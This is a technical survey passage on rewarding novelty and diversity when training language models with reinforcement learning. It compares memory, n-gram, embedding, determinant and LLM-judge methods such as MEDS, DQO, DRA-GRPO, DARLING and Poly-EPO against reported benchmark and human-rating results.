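A frozen set doesn't show when the policy has replaced an old cliché with a new one, but a memory of responses from earlier in training does. "The Salt Ledger" scores 1 the first time and 0 after that, because its nearest stored response is then itself. The other hard case, the two alternating clichés, also scores 0 once the memory contains them.

If the memory keeps every response and the reward is based on the distance to the nearest one, the reward for a fixed response can fall but never rise, because adding an entry can shorten that distance but not lengthen it. An average distance can rise or fall, depending on what the policy adds.

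The designer also has to decide whether prompts share a memory. Hu and colleagues keep a separate memory for each prompt and reward correct answers for their distance from the nearest stored response or sibling. Curiosity-driven red-teaming, which trains a model to find prompts that provoke unsafe replies, uses a running memory of its earlier attempts. A per-prompt memory is empty the first time its prompt comes up, so it has no effect on the first pass through the training data. A shared memory takes effect during that first pass and can detect a policy that tells the same joke in reply to every prompt. But it can also lower the score of a correct "12" because another problem had the same answer. Both kinds of memory grow throughout training and take longer to search as they do.

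A more serious problem is that a full memory can penalise the best answer because it has already been found. Suppose the reward is quality plus half the distance to the nearest stored response. "Tide and Thyme", with a quality of 0.9, earns 1.4 the first time and 0.9 after that. Any new name with a quality above 0.4 now beats it, and GRPO will make "Tide and Thyme" less likely whenever it appears beside such names. Those names lose their own bonus once they are stored. This is acceptable in a search that stops when it finds a solution, but a policy has to keep producing its good answers.

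Making the novelty term smaller than the gaps in quality between responses would help. Another remedy is to treat successes and failures differently. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) keeps two memories and rewards a response for resembling past successes and for differing from past failures. This protects the best answer, but it also rewards the policy for repeating it, which is a poor way to maintain several good answers. Keeping only the memory of failures protects the best answer without rewarding repetition.

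### MEDS: a memory for mistakes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, use such a memory in a method called MEDS. It charges the policy for making the same kind of mistake repeatedly, so it is a penalty for familiarity rather than a reward for novelty. For each math problem it proceeds as follows:

1. It takes an incorrect solution and finds the first token of the final answer.
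2. It reads off the score that each of the model's last 14 layers gives to that token. These 14 numbers stand for the solution.
3. It groups the stored lists for that problem with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without needing to know how many there are.
4. It subtracts a penalty from the solution's reward that grows with the size $n$ of its cluster.

The 14 numbers replace an embedding of the text. Liu and colleagues argue that solutions with similar reasoning should develop their answers through the layers in similar ways. In one example, they asked for the smallest number with three different divisors that add up to 2022. The correct answer is 1344. Two wrong solutions, which gave 1342 and 1351, fell in the same cluster, while another solution that gave 1342 fell in a different one. Comparing final answers would have grouped the two 1342 solutions together and separated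 them from the 1351 solution.

For the two smaller models in the experiments, the penalty is

$$\min\big(0.1 \ln(n+1),\; 0.2\big)$$

Each member of a cluster of two receives a penalty of 0.11. The penalty reaches its cap at seven members, so a mistake made seventy times is penalized no more heavily than one made seven times. For the largest model, Liu and colleagues used penalties one-fifth as large.

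The paper also proves that such a penalty can't reduce the average quality reward if the penalized responses are never better than the others. In the exact solution for training under a KL penalty, subtracting a penalty of $c$ from a response's reward multiplies its probability by $\exp(-c/\beta)$ before rescaling, so probability moves from penalized responses to the others. The condition holds when the memory contains only mistakes, as the paper's training details specify. It would fail if repeated correct answers were also penalized, and the paper's general description of the method mentions storing all responses. The experiments build on DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, so the theorem describes them only loosely.

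The memory needs little storage and adds little training time. With 16 responses per problem on each pass through the data, it holds at most 80 lists of 14 numbers per problem after five passes. Training took about 6% longer than DAPO over 50 steps and 9% longer over 100. The first pass mainly fills the memory and does not change the rewards.

The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@128 after it.

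| Model | Untrained | DAPO | MEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.4 / 75.4 | 46.6 / 80.3 | 52.5 / 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.6 / 75.7 | 55.6 / 82.9 | 56.5 / 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 / 75.6 | 63.1 / 80.2 | 66.7 / 84.6 |

MEDS had the best average every time. Its advantage over DAPO is only about a point for the middle model, and over half of the largest model's gain at pass@128 comes from one test, OlympiadBench. Responses grew more alike during training under both methods, though less so under MEDS, according to a language model's ratings of their variety.

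It is less clear whether MEDS works because it recognises kinds of mistakes. When Liu and colleagues put all the mistakes on a problem into one cluster, the middle model scored 55.1 and 82.6 on the two measures, slightly below DAPO, which suggests the clusters matter. But they also tried three other ways of building the lists of numbers, and none beat DAPO on both measures.

As a check on the clusters, Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted 800 wrong solutions into 11 types of error. The clusters and Claude agreed 61% of the time on whether two solutions belonged together. Putting every solution in one cluster matched Claude 45% of the time, so treating every pair as different would have matched about 55% of the time. The clusters therefore did only about six points better than a rule that ignores the solutions.

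### Human writing and training corpora

Measuring historical novelty requires a record of what people have written, and the closest available substitute is the text a model learned from. A reward based on this *training corpus* would favour responses unlike anything in it. As with a reward based on a frozen model, a given response would get the same score throughout training. So far, researchers have mainly used such comparisons to evaluate finished models.

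The older approach is to look for shared runs of words. *CreativityPrism* (2025) defines the Creativity Index as the share of a text's words that appear in sequences absent from a large corpus, averaged over sequence lengths from 5 to 12. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) applied a similar idea to models of up to 12 billion parameters and their full training corpus of 334 billion tokens. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the corpus was collected. The date matters because a quarter of the corpus's held-out test texts shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data.

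In text from the largest model, 93% of ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% in the human text. But 8% of the model's two-token sequences were new, compared with 5% in the human text. Much of the long copied material was software licences and standard code. Larger models copied more, and so did models restricted to more likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, which concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, only 71% of ten-token sequences were new.

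An earlier study of smaller models, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), found the reverse, with the models' short sequences less novel than those in human text and their long sequences more novel. Merrill and colleagues suggest that their larger models and corpora may explain the difference.

Checking for shared sequences is a lenient test of novelty, because a paraphrase of a training document passes. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compare meaning instead, defining a text's novelty as its cosine distance to the nearest passage in the corpus. Even new human text resembles something in a large corpus, so they divide each similarity score by the median for human text of the same kind and length. A result of 1 means the text is as close to the corpus as human writing usually is, and a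 lower result means it is more novel.

They tested two families of small open models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models continued human documents, SmolLM scored about 1, and SmolLM2's text was slightly less novel than human writing. Without a document to continue, both families produced text closer to the corpus. The larger SmolLM2 models were less novel than the smaller ones, consistent with Merrill and colleagues' finding, though all of these models are far smaller than current commercial ones.

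The storage and compute required probably explain why nobody in these studies trained on such a score. The index that Merrill and colleagues built takes up nearly 10 terabytes. Davydov and colleagues needed about 20 terabytes and 8,000 GPU-hours, although searches take little compute once the index exists. They name a training reward as a possible future use. A single step of MEDS training produces 8,192 responses, and each would need its own search.

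Nonsense is also far from everything in the corpus, so Davydov and colleagues restricted several comparisons to answers that a benchmark marked as correct. On those, models trained to follow instructions were consistently more novel than the versions without that training. Some of their examples make this result less impressive. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, one such model warned of a blocked digestive system, while the reference answer is that the gum passes through. The model's answer scored 0.51, about half the usual similarity for a human answer. Asked how many people were in its family, the same model replied that "as an AI, I don't have personal experiences", and scored 0.52. That reply is rare in the corpus but familiar to people who use chatbots.

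## Measuring novelty by distance between texts

The simplest ways to score a response's novelty are to count the words it shares with the texts in its reference set and to measure the distance between its embedding and theirs. Both run quickly enough to score every response during training.

### Shared runs of words

An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words. If $g_n(y)$ is the set of n-grams in a response $y$, and $g_n(S)$ is the set of those that occur anywhere in the reference set, one novelty score is the share of the response's n-grams that are new:

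$$N_n(y; S) = 1 - \frac{|g_n(y) \cap g_n(S)|}{|g_n(y)|}$$

In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen and colleagues use a token-based score much like the Creativity Index, but they compare a response with its siblings or a base model's answers instead of the large corpus.

*Self-BLEU* builds on BLEU, a translation score that rises as two texts share more runs of one to four words. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, turn it into a reward. They average the BLEU scores of response $y_i$ against each of its siblings in a group of $G$, and subtract the result from 1:

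$$N(y_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \text{BLEU}(y_i, y_j)$$

All these scores depend on exact wording. "Tide and Thyme" contains the pairs "tide and" and "and thyme", while "Thyme and Tide" contains "thyme and" and "and tide". The names use the same three words but have no pair in common, so a measure based on word pairs scores them as completely different. Longer paraphrases score as new for the same reason.

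### Mean and nearest-neighbour distance

Embeddings are meant to solve this problem. The score can be the mean cosine distance $d$ to the whole reference set, the average over the $k$ nearest members, as in novelty search, or the distance to the nearest member alone:

$$N_{\text{near}}(y; S) = \min_{s \in S} d(y,s)$$

Suppose an embedding model gives "Tide and Thyme" (A) and "Thyme and Tide" (A′) a cosine similarity of 0.95. "The Harbour Cup" (B) has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them, and the random string (G) has a similarity of 0.1 to everything. Scoring each response against its three siblings gives these distances:

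| Response | Mean | Two nearest | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| A′ | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A has a near-copy in the group, but its mean distance is still three-quarters of B's because its large distances to B and G raise the average. Under the nearest-neighbour score, A scores a tenth as much as B. The drawback is that a single chance duplicate removes almost the whole reward from both copies. Averaging over the $k$ nearest neighbours is a compromise, but $k$ has to be small compared with the group. Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbours, which would be all the siblings in a group of 16, so the score would be the mean again.

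The mean can also score a repetitive group above a varied one. Two unrelated clichés, each given twice, have an average distance of 0.67. Four different names, each at a distance of 0.5 from the others, average 0.5, so a reward based on the mean gives the clichés the higher score. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses the same average to measure how varied a model's answers are, so the problem affects evaluation as well as training.

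### The determinant and DQO

A determinant scores the whole group at once. Put the similarities between $k$ responses into a table $L$ with ones on the diagonal. If the embeddings all have length 1, the determinant of $L$ is the squared volume of the slanted box that has the embeddings as its edges. For two responses with similarity $s$ it is

$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

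This is about 0.10 for A and A′ and 0.75 for A and B. Two identical responses make the box completely flat, so the group of two clichés, each given twice, scores 0. The four names with similarities of 0.5 score 0.31. The determinant therefore ranks these two groups in the opposite order from the mean.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, train on this measure with a method called Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). For each prompt it samples a small group, usually of four, and maximises

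$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x, y_i) + \alpha \log \det L$$

minus a KL penalty. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much diversity counts. They show that when $\alpha$ equals the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy picks groups in proportion to the squared volume of a box whose edges are longer for better responses. Good responses lengthen the edges and different ones widen the angles. The result assumes that the policy can choose a group jointly, though. A language model draws each response separately, so it can spread its probability over many answers but can't make sure that four particular draws differ.

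The logarithm causes a practical problem. A near-duplicate brings the determinant close to zero and its logarithm far below zero, which can swamp the quality reward. DQO therefore adds the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It then credits each response with the difference it makes to the group:

$$\log \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)}$$

where $L_{-i}$ leaves out response $i$. In the café group, A and A′ each get 0.41, B gets 0.60 and G gets 0.69. Adding $I$ keeps the credit between 0 and $\log(1+k)$, but it also makes the measure much more lenient with duplicates. A's credit is now about two-thirds of B's, not far from the ratio under the plain mean. When Chen and colleagues cut the weight of $I$ to a tenth on a set of general instructions called Dolly, the share of distinct four-word runs rose from 0.69 to 0.96, and the average quality reward fell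 from 6.56 to 3.44.

They compared the determinant with the mean by asking trained models for a city to visit and a short reason. Each model answered 100 times. The last column is calculated from the counts they give.

| Reward | Different cities | Two most common | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | 2 | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 6% |
| Quality and mean distance | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 62% |
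| Quality and determinant | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22 | 71% |

As expected, the model trained with the mean-distance reward mostly alternated between two cities. But most of the improvement over GRPO came from having any diversity reward at all, and the model trained with the determinant reward named most of its extra cities only once.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DQO raised pass@10 to 91.2%, from 87.9% with GRPO, while pass@1 barely changed (76.8% and 76.3%). GRPO with an entropy bonus did slightly better still on both measures, but it did badly on Dolly. DQO improved the average reward on Dolly from 5.65 to 5.92. That gain may not mean much, because DQO's reward is 5.92 in one table and 6.56 in another for what appears to be the same setting, a gap more than twice the size of the gain. The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

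### Discounting redundant siblings: DRA-GRPO

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, keep the quality reward but divide it by the response's total similarity to its group, counting its similarity of 1 to itself:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(y_i, y_j)}$$

The division greatly affects the café policy once random strings have become rare. In a group of A, A, A′ and B, the plain rewards gave B an advantage of −1.73. The adjusted rewards are 0.26 for each of the three thyme names and 0.28 for B, so B's advantage becomes +1.70. GRPO magnifies this tiny gap in reward because it divides by the standard deviation. Dividing the reward also keeps an answer worth zero at zero, however unusual it is, which an added bonus would not guarantee.

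They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 7,000 maths problems, with six responses to each. The method raised average accuracy on five tests from 54.8% to 56.7% when added to plain GRPO, and from 56.0% to 58.2% when added to Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Each training step took about 6% longer.

These averages give small tests as much weight as large ones. The improvement over plain GRPO is four more solved problems: two of the 30 on AIME24, one of the 40 on AMC23 and one of the 500 on MATH-500. The scores on the other two tests are identical. Four problems are too few to show that the method works. All the scores are pass@1, so they also don't show whether the trained model solves problems in a wider range of ways.

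To motivate the method, Chen and colleagues checked whether responses with embeddings further apart also had rewards further apart. They found no significant correlation for over 80% of about 3,000 prompts. But if each prompt had six responses, as in training, each test used only 15 pairs and would often miss a real correlation.

### Crediting what a response adds

DQO's credit is an example of a *leave-one-out* score, which measures a group's diversity $D$ with and without a response and rewards the difference:

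$$M_i = D(\text{group}) - D(\text{group without } y_i)$$

*SetPO* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning problems, measuring diversity by how densely the responses cluster in meaning. It shows that rarer kinds of solution receive larger credits.

Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör use a simpler measure for literary translation. Their $D$ is the number of distinct pairs of adjacent words in the group divided by the total number of pairs. The reward is $0.5 + 5M_i$, clipped to between 0 and 1, so a response that doesn't change the group's variety gets 0.5. In a group of A, A, A′ and B, six of the eight pairs are distinct, so $D$ is 0.75. Removing one copy of A raises $D$ to 1, so each copy gets 0. Removing B instead lowers $D$ to 0.67, so B gets 0.92. A′ also gets 0.92, because no other name contains its pairs.

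They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on translated books and then trained it with GRPO on 5,000 sentences. The reward combined the leave-one-out score, weighted at 0.2, with two translation-quality scores and a penalty for translations of the wrong length. The penalty stopped the model from padding. The table compares this with training on quality and length alone. MTLD measures how far a text runs, on average, before its words start to repeat too much.

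| Direction | BLEU without | BLEU with | MTLD without | MTLD with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English | 21.2 | 19.4 | 133 | 155 |
| English to Turkish | 10.0 | 7.2 | 202 | 1,102 |
| German to English | 28.2 | 26.9 | 111 | 122 |
| English to German | 19.6 | 18.1 | 199 | 198 |

Vocabulary became more varied in three of the four translation directions. BLEU, here measured against a human translation, fell in all four. COMET, a learned measure of whether the meaning survives, rose for English to Turkish and hardly changed in the other three. One would expect some of this drop in BLEU if the model chooses less common but valid words.

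The fivefold jump for English to Turkish is probably an oddity of MTLD. The score rose from 133 to 1,086 when the weight on the Self-BLEU reward went from 0.1 to 0.2, then fell to 182 at 0.3, with slightly less weight on BLEU and COMET. Each result comes from a single training run, and nobody rated the translations by hand. The reward compares alternative translations of one sentence, whereas the test takes a single translation of each sentence and measures the vocabulary of the whole set. The test therefore shows that the model uses a more varied vocabulary, but it is little evidence of whether the model would offer a reader several distinct versions.

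### What embeddings leave out

An embedding can place two texts close together even when one contradicts the other. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in whether the money "may" or "may very well" be available. Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found, on a small set of sentences, that every model gave negated sentences and sentences with opposite words a higher average similarity than sentences that experts considered alike in meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) links such errors to a definition of similarity based mainly on topic. A novelty reward that uses embeddings could therefore treat advice to take a job and advice to turn it down as near-duplicates.

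The distance between texts also depends mostly on their topic. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, sampled answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts. Answers to the same prompt were on average 0.10 apart when they came from the same model and 0.18 apart when they came from different models. Pairs drawn at random across all prompts were 0.90 apart. A policy can therefore gain much more distance by changing the subject than by finding another answer to the question.

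The embedding in that study barely responded to length or formatting. Across 500 pairs of answers, its similarity scores had a correlation of 0.08 with similarity in length, 0.14 with similarity in the use of lists, and about zero with similarity in the use of headings. This is useful for a novelty reward, because a model could otherwise raise its score by turning a paragraph into bullet points. But Davydov and colleagues note that search systems built on embeddings favour short documents and information near the start of a document, so a long response could seem more novel than it is.

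Which texts count as different depends on the embedding the designer picks. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with as many by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the average distance between essays is 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an embedding of style, it is 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. In DQO's experiments, swapping one general-purpose embedding for another made little difference, but all of them were embeddings of meaning.

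Comparing texts across languages is similarly difficult. If a model answers the café prompt with a Turkish translation of "The Harbour Cup", an n-gram score counts the answer as entirely new. Developers of multilingual embeddings usually train them to put translations close together, so a novelty score based on one would be low, while a score based on an English-only embedding could be high or low. DRA-GRPO uses an English embedding, but its prompt requires answers to be only in English. Word counts aren't comparable between languages either. Turkish builds many forms from one stem by adding suffixes, and GPT-4o's translations scored 1,027 on MTLD in Turkish and 150 in English.

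Mathematical solutions may be the hardest case, because two methods can share nearly all their vocabulary. DRA-GRPO's examples include two correct solutions to this problem: what is the largest remainder that 2015 can leave when divided by a smaller positive whole number? The first tries divisors near 1008 and finds a remainder of 1007. The second uses the fact that a remainder one less than the divisor requires the divisor to divide 2016, and the largest such divisor below 2015 is 1008. It also tries 1007, 1008 and 1009, so the two texts contain many of the same numbers and the difference in method takes up only a few lines. The quality rewards were almost identical, at 2.103 and 2.110. Chen and colleagues use the example to show that the quality reward does not distinguish between methods. The example does not show whether embeddings would, and the reward they propose depends on that.

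### Agreement with human judgments

Qiu and colleagues also asked people to compare 90 pairs of answers, some edited to vary their form. Three people rated each pair for overall similarity, and later for meaning and form separately. Overall ratings depended mostly on meaning, with a smaller independent effect of form. The table shows rank correlations with the meaning ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

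| Measure | Correlation with human ratings of meaning |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.42 |
| BLEU | 0.54 |
| Embeddings compared sentence by sentence | 0.61 |

These gaps are uncertain with only 90 pairs, but there is no sign here that the embedding of a whole answer captures meaning better than shared words do, as it is supposed to. The sentence comparison used the same embedding model, so a designer could try it without changing much else. For form, the correlation with whole-answer embeddings was 0.14, too low to distinguish from chance.

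Embeddings can also exaggerate differences between groups. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ideas from people with ideas from a model. The gap in diversity was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large when measured by embeddings as when measured by sorting the ideas into categories. The paper cautions that neither figure is the true gap, since the measures capture different things.

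The most direct evidence about training comes from *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further on fiction, then applied GRPO with one of two diversity rewards. One was the average cosine distance between stories. The other rewarded variety in genre, tone, style and names, as labelled by a language model. The coverage figures are the share of possible genres, tones and styles that appeared among ten stories.

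| Measure | Before GRPO | Cosine reward | Category reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.174 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Genre coverage | 0.270 | 0.319 | 0.382 |
| Tone coverage | 0.717 | 0.616 | 0.832 |
| Style coverage | 0.684 | 0.539 | 0.801 |

As expected, the category reward does well on the categories it was trained for. The cosine reward spread the embeddings out, but the stories became less varied in tone and style. Rewarding the categories, however, raised the cosine distance almost as much as rewarding the distance itself.

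Solati Dehkordi and Lampos then had people rate sets of five stories for 30 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The category-trained model scored 3.87 for diversity. Diversified DPO, an earlier method that gives responses with distant embeddings more weight in training, had the highest cosine distance of all the models in their main comparison but scored 2.95 for diversity. Its stories were mostly unfinished and scored 1.79 for quality, which may have lowered the diversity ratings. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites research showing that people often mix up variety and quality when they rate diversity.

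DQO came last in the same study, at 2.82, with a quality score of 4.01. This conflicts with a small study by its developers, in which people found its responses to 18 prompts more varied than those of a model trained for quality alone. However, the two studies used different comparisons, and in the story experiments DQO had raised the cosine distance only from 0.125 to 0.135. Its low rating is therefore better evidence that this run pushed weakly for diversity than that the determinant is a poor measure.

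## Language models and classifiers as judges of novelty

Word counts and embeddings often fail to distinguish a new idea from a new wording, so several training methods use a language model or classifier to compare responses. The model can judge whether two responses give essentially the same answer, group responses by idea or strategy, or rate how new a response is compared with earlier ones. A model that does one of these tasks well may do another badly.

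### Same answer or different

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), scores novelty with an *equivalence classifier*, a model that predicts whether two responses mean the same thing. NoveltyBench included a classifier trained on human labels for pairs of responses to open-ended chat prompts, but it could process only 512 tokens. Li and colleagues used the same labels to train a new one that can process 8,192.

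Those labels don't cover mathematics, so for the mathematics classifier Li and colleagues collected solutions from eight models, had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label pairs of them as equivalent or not, and trained a 4-billion-parameter embedding model on the labeled pairs. The classifier therefore learned what counts as equivalent from a language model's judgments.

In both versions, a response's novelty score is the share of its siblings that differ from it. Li and colleagues give the example of four jokes about programming. Two play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two resemble nothing else in the group. Each bug joke differs from two of its three siblings, so it scores 2/3, while each of the others scores 3/3. DARLING multiplies this score by the quality reward.

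A classifier can replace each distance in the previous section's mean with 0 if it counts the two responses as the same, or 1 if it counts them as different. If it counts four moderately different names as all different, they score 1 and no longer rank below two clichés that are each given twice.

The drawbacks are that the score can't show partial similarity and that the verdicts can conflict. A classifier may match response A with B and B with C, but not A with C. DARLING sorts the responses into separate groups, so it has to override one of those three verdicts.

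After training with the classifier, the distinct count was 5.49, compared with 3.59 after training with a reward for new four-word sequences. But the count comes from NoveltyBench, whose classifier was trained on the same human labels as the reward classifier. Some of the gap may exist because the policy learned what these particular labelers consider different.

### Grouping solutions by strategy

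When a problem has one correct answer, correct solutions can differ only in how they reach it. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the equation $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ as an example. Two solutions that apply the quadratic formula but simplify it differently use the same strategy, though they may count as diverse under a measure based on tokens or embeddings. Factoring the expression into $(x-2)(x-3)$ is a different strategy.

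Their method, Uniqueness-Aware RL, uses an LLM judge to make this distinction. The judge is a larger model from the policy's family, such as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. It receives the problem and all eight sampled solutions in one prompt, then writes out its criteria and an explanation of which solutions belong together. The prompt includes an instruction to separate solutions only if their overall strategies are completely distinct. An OpenAI model converts the explanation into a list of group numbers using two further prompts.

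The method then scales each solution's GRPO advantage by the size $f_i$ of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The setting $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (ordinary GRPO) to 1. With $\alpha = 1$, a correct solution keeps its full advantage if no other solution shares its strategy, and a quarter of it if it is one of four solutions that share a strategy.

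Hu and colleagues report a score that is roughly the average pass@$k$ for $k$ from 1 to 64. The table gives this score for Qwen2.5-7B. HLE refers to the text-only mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test.

| Model | AIME | HLE | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.555 |
| GRPO | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.228 | 0.560 |
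| Uniqueness-Aware RL | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.236 | 0.564 |

The gains are clear on the two mathematics tests and very small in medicine. They shrink as the number of attempts grows. When the average runs up to 256 attempts, the trained model and the original tie on HLE at 0.291. Hu and colleagues also used a newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen to compare the method with other training recipes meant to preserve exploration. The method beat the best of these by 0.012 on HLE and 0.004 in physics.

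### Rewarding a set of solutions together

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, also have a judge sort eight solutions by strategy in a single call, but they score sets of solutions instead of single ones. The method forms subsets of $n$ solutions from the eight and gives each subset the score

$$f = (\text{average quality reward}) \times \frac{\text{number of different strategies}}{n}$$

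A solution's advantage is the average score of the subsets that contain it minus the average score of all subsets. The judge doesn't have to reread the solutions, because the number of strategies in each subset can be counted from the group labels.

Suppose three of four solutions to the quadratic equation use the formula correctly and the fourth tries factoring but makes a mistake. The subset of three formula solutions scores $1 \times 1/3 = 0.33$. Each subset of three that includes the failed attempt scores $2/3 \times 2/3 = 0.44$. So the failed attempt gets a positive advantage, and the correct solutions get a slightly negative one.

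The next table shows how each method would treat this group, both as it is and if the factoring had succeeded. The methods use different scales, so only the signs and the proportions within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Formula, when factoring fails | Failed factoring | Formula, when factoring succeeds | Successful factoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| DARLING | +0.08 | −0.25 | −0.17 | +0.50 |
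| Uniqueness-Aware RL, $\alpha = 1$ | +0.19 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Poly-EPO, subsets of three | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.08 |

Uniqueness-Aware RL gets no training signal from a group in which every solution is correct, because it applies its novelty weights to advantages that are already zero. This limits it on easy problems, where an alternative solution is most likely to succeed. DARLING multiplies the rewards by a novelty score before it computes the advantages, so it can still favour the rarer method when every solution is correct.

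The methods also treat failed attempts differently. In Uniqueness-Aware RL, a failed attempt keeps the full penalty if no other solution shares its strategy, and only a quarter of it if all four solutions do. The update therefore discourages an unusual mistake more than a common one. Orney and colleagues want the opposite, because a good strategy may fail the first few times a model tries it. Their method relies more on the judge, which has to distinguish an unfinished but promising solution from a confused one. If the judge puts the confused solution in a group of its own, that solution earns the same credit as the promising one.

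Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen on about 53,000 mathematics problems, comparing Poly-EPO with plain GRPO and with a version of GRPO that adds a bonus for solutions in small groups. Poly-EPO raised pass@$k$ by up to 20% on the test sets. The untrained model began to outperform both GRPO versions at 32 attempts. The version with the bonus used the same judge and the same kind of grouping as Poly-EPO, so success depends on the rule that turns groups into rewards as well as on a usable judge.

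A smaller experiment shows how much a result can depend on the definition of "different". A 1.7-billion-parameter model had to find pairs of numbers that satisfy an equation such as $y = x^2 + 3x + 7$, and each distinct pair counted as a separate strategy. Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO on such synthetic tasks. But a model can solve this equation by picking any $x$ and calculating $y$, so a single method can produce any number of "strategies".

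### Rating a response against earlier ones

Sorting siblings compares them only with each other, so it doesn't show whether a strategy is new to the policy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses long-term novelty for this reason.

A judge could detect repetition over the course of training if its prompt included earlier outputs. ExTra and MEDS store earlier responses and compare new ones with them using distances or clusters of numbers. A judge could instead be given the stored responses and the new one, and rate the new one's novelty from 1 to 5.

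Researchers have studied in some detail a similar task, rating the novelty of research ideas against published work. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a test, RINoBench, from 1,381 ideas in papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They used the conference reviewers' scores as the correct ones and kept only papers on which the reviewers nearly agreed. Seven language models then rated the ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related works in the prompt.

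None of the seven models correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas with a score of 1, and five also missed every idea with a score of 5. Most of their ratings were 3 or 4, so they overrated the least novel ideas and underrated the most novel ones. The two best models, GPT-5 and o3, were off by 0.93 points on average. Given the distribution of scores in the test, always answering 3 would give an average error of only 0.86.

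The models' written explanations were much better than their ratings. In a check by GPT-4.1, the explanations covered 86% to 90% of the points that reviewers had made about what was already known, and rarely contained invented ones. So the models usually found the overlap with earlier work but still gave the wrong novelty rating. Part of the error may come from the labels, since the reviewers scored novelty together with significance and had the whole paper, while the models had only a short summary.

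*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that LLM judges were generous specifically to research questions written by language models. The judges rated these questions as highly novel and preferred them to research questions from published papers, even more strongly when both kinds appeared in the same prompt. Experts in the field preferred the questions from the papers.

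The size of the judges' preference is hard to interpret, because the study compares the best of five generated questions with a single question from a paper. If all six were equally good and the scores were random and never tied, a generated question would win five times out of six. The judges' disagreement with the experts is better evidence of a problem. The experts found many of the generated questions too narrow or too closely tied to one source. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had judges score narrowness explicitly, the results matched the experts' views on which questions were obvious. This is some evidence that a judge can detect a fault if the prompt names it.

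### How much the wording matters

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models as judges of novelty. In one set of paired ideas, the more novel idea came from a highly rated conference paper whose originality the reviewers had praised. The other came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only the research area's name and a request for a novel idea. A computer science professor who judged 30 of these pairs without knowing the sources chose the human idea every time. Most of the 30 were pairs the best model had got wrong.

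One version of the prompt said that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another version left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. Leaving out the reviewers changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and lowered its accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%. Ties count as failures in the accuracy figure, so part of the drop may come from pairs on which the judge became undecided.

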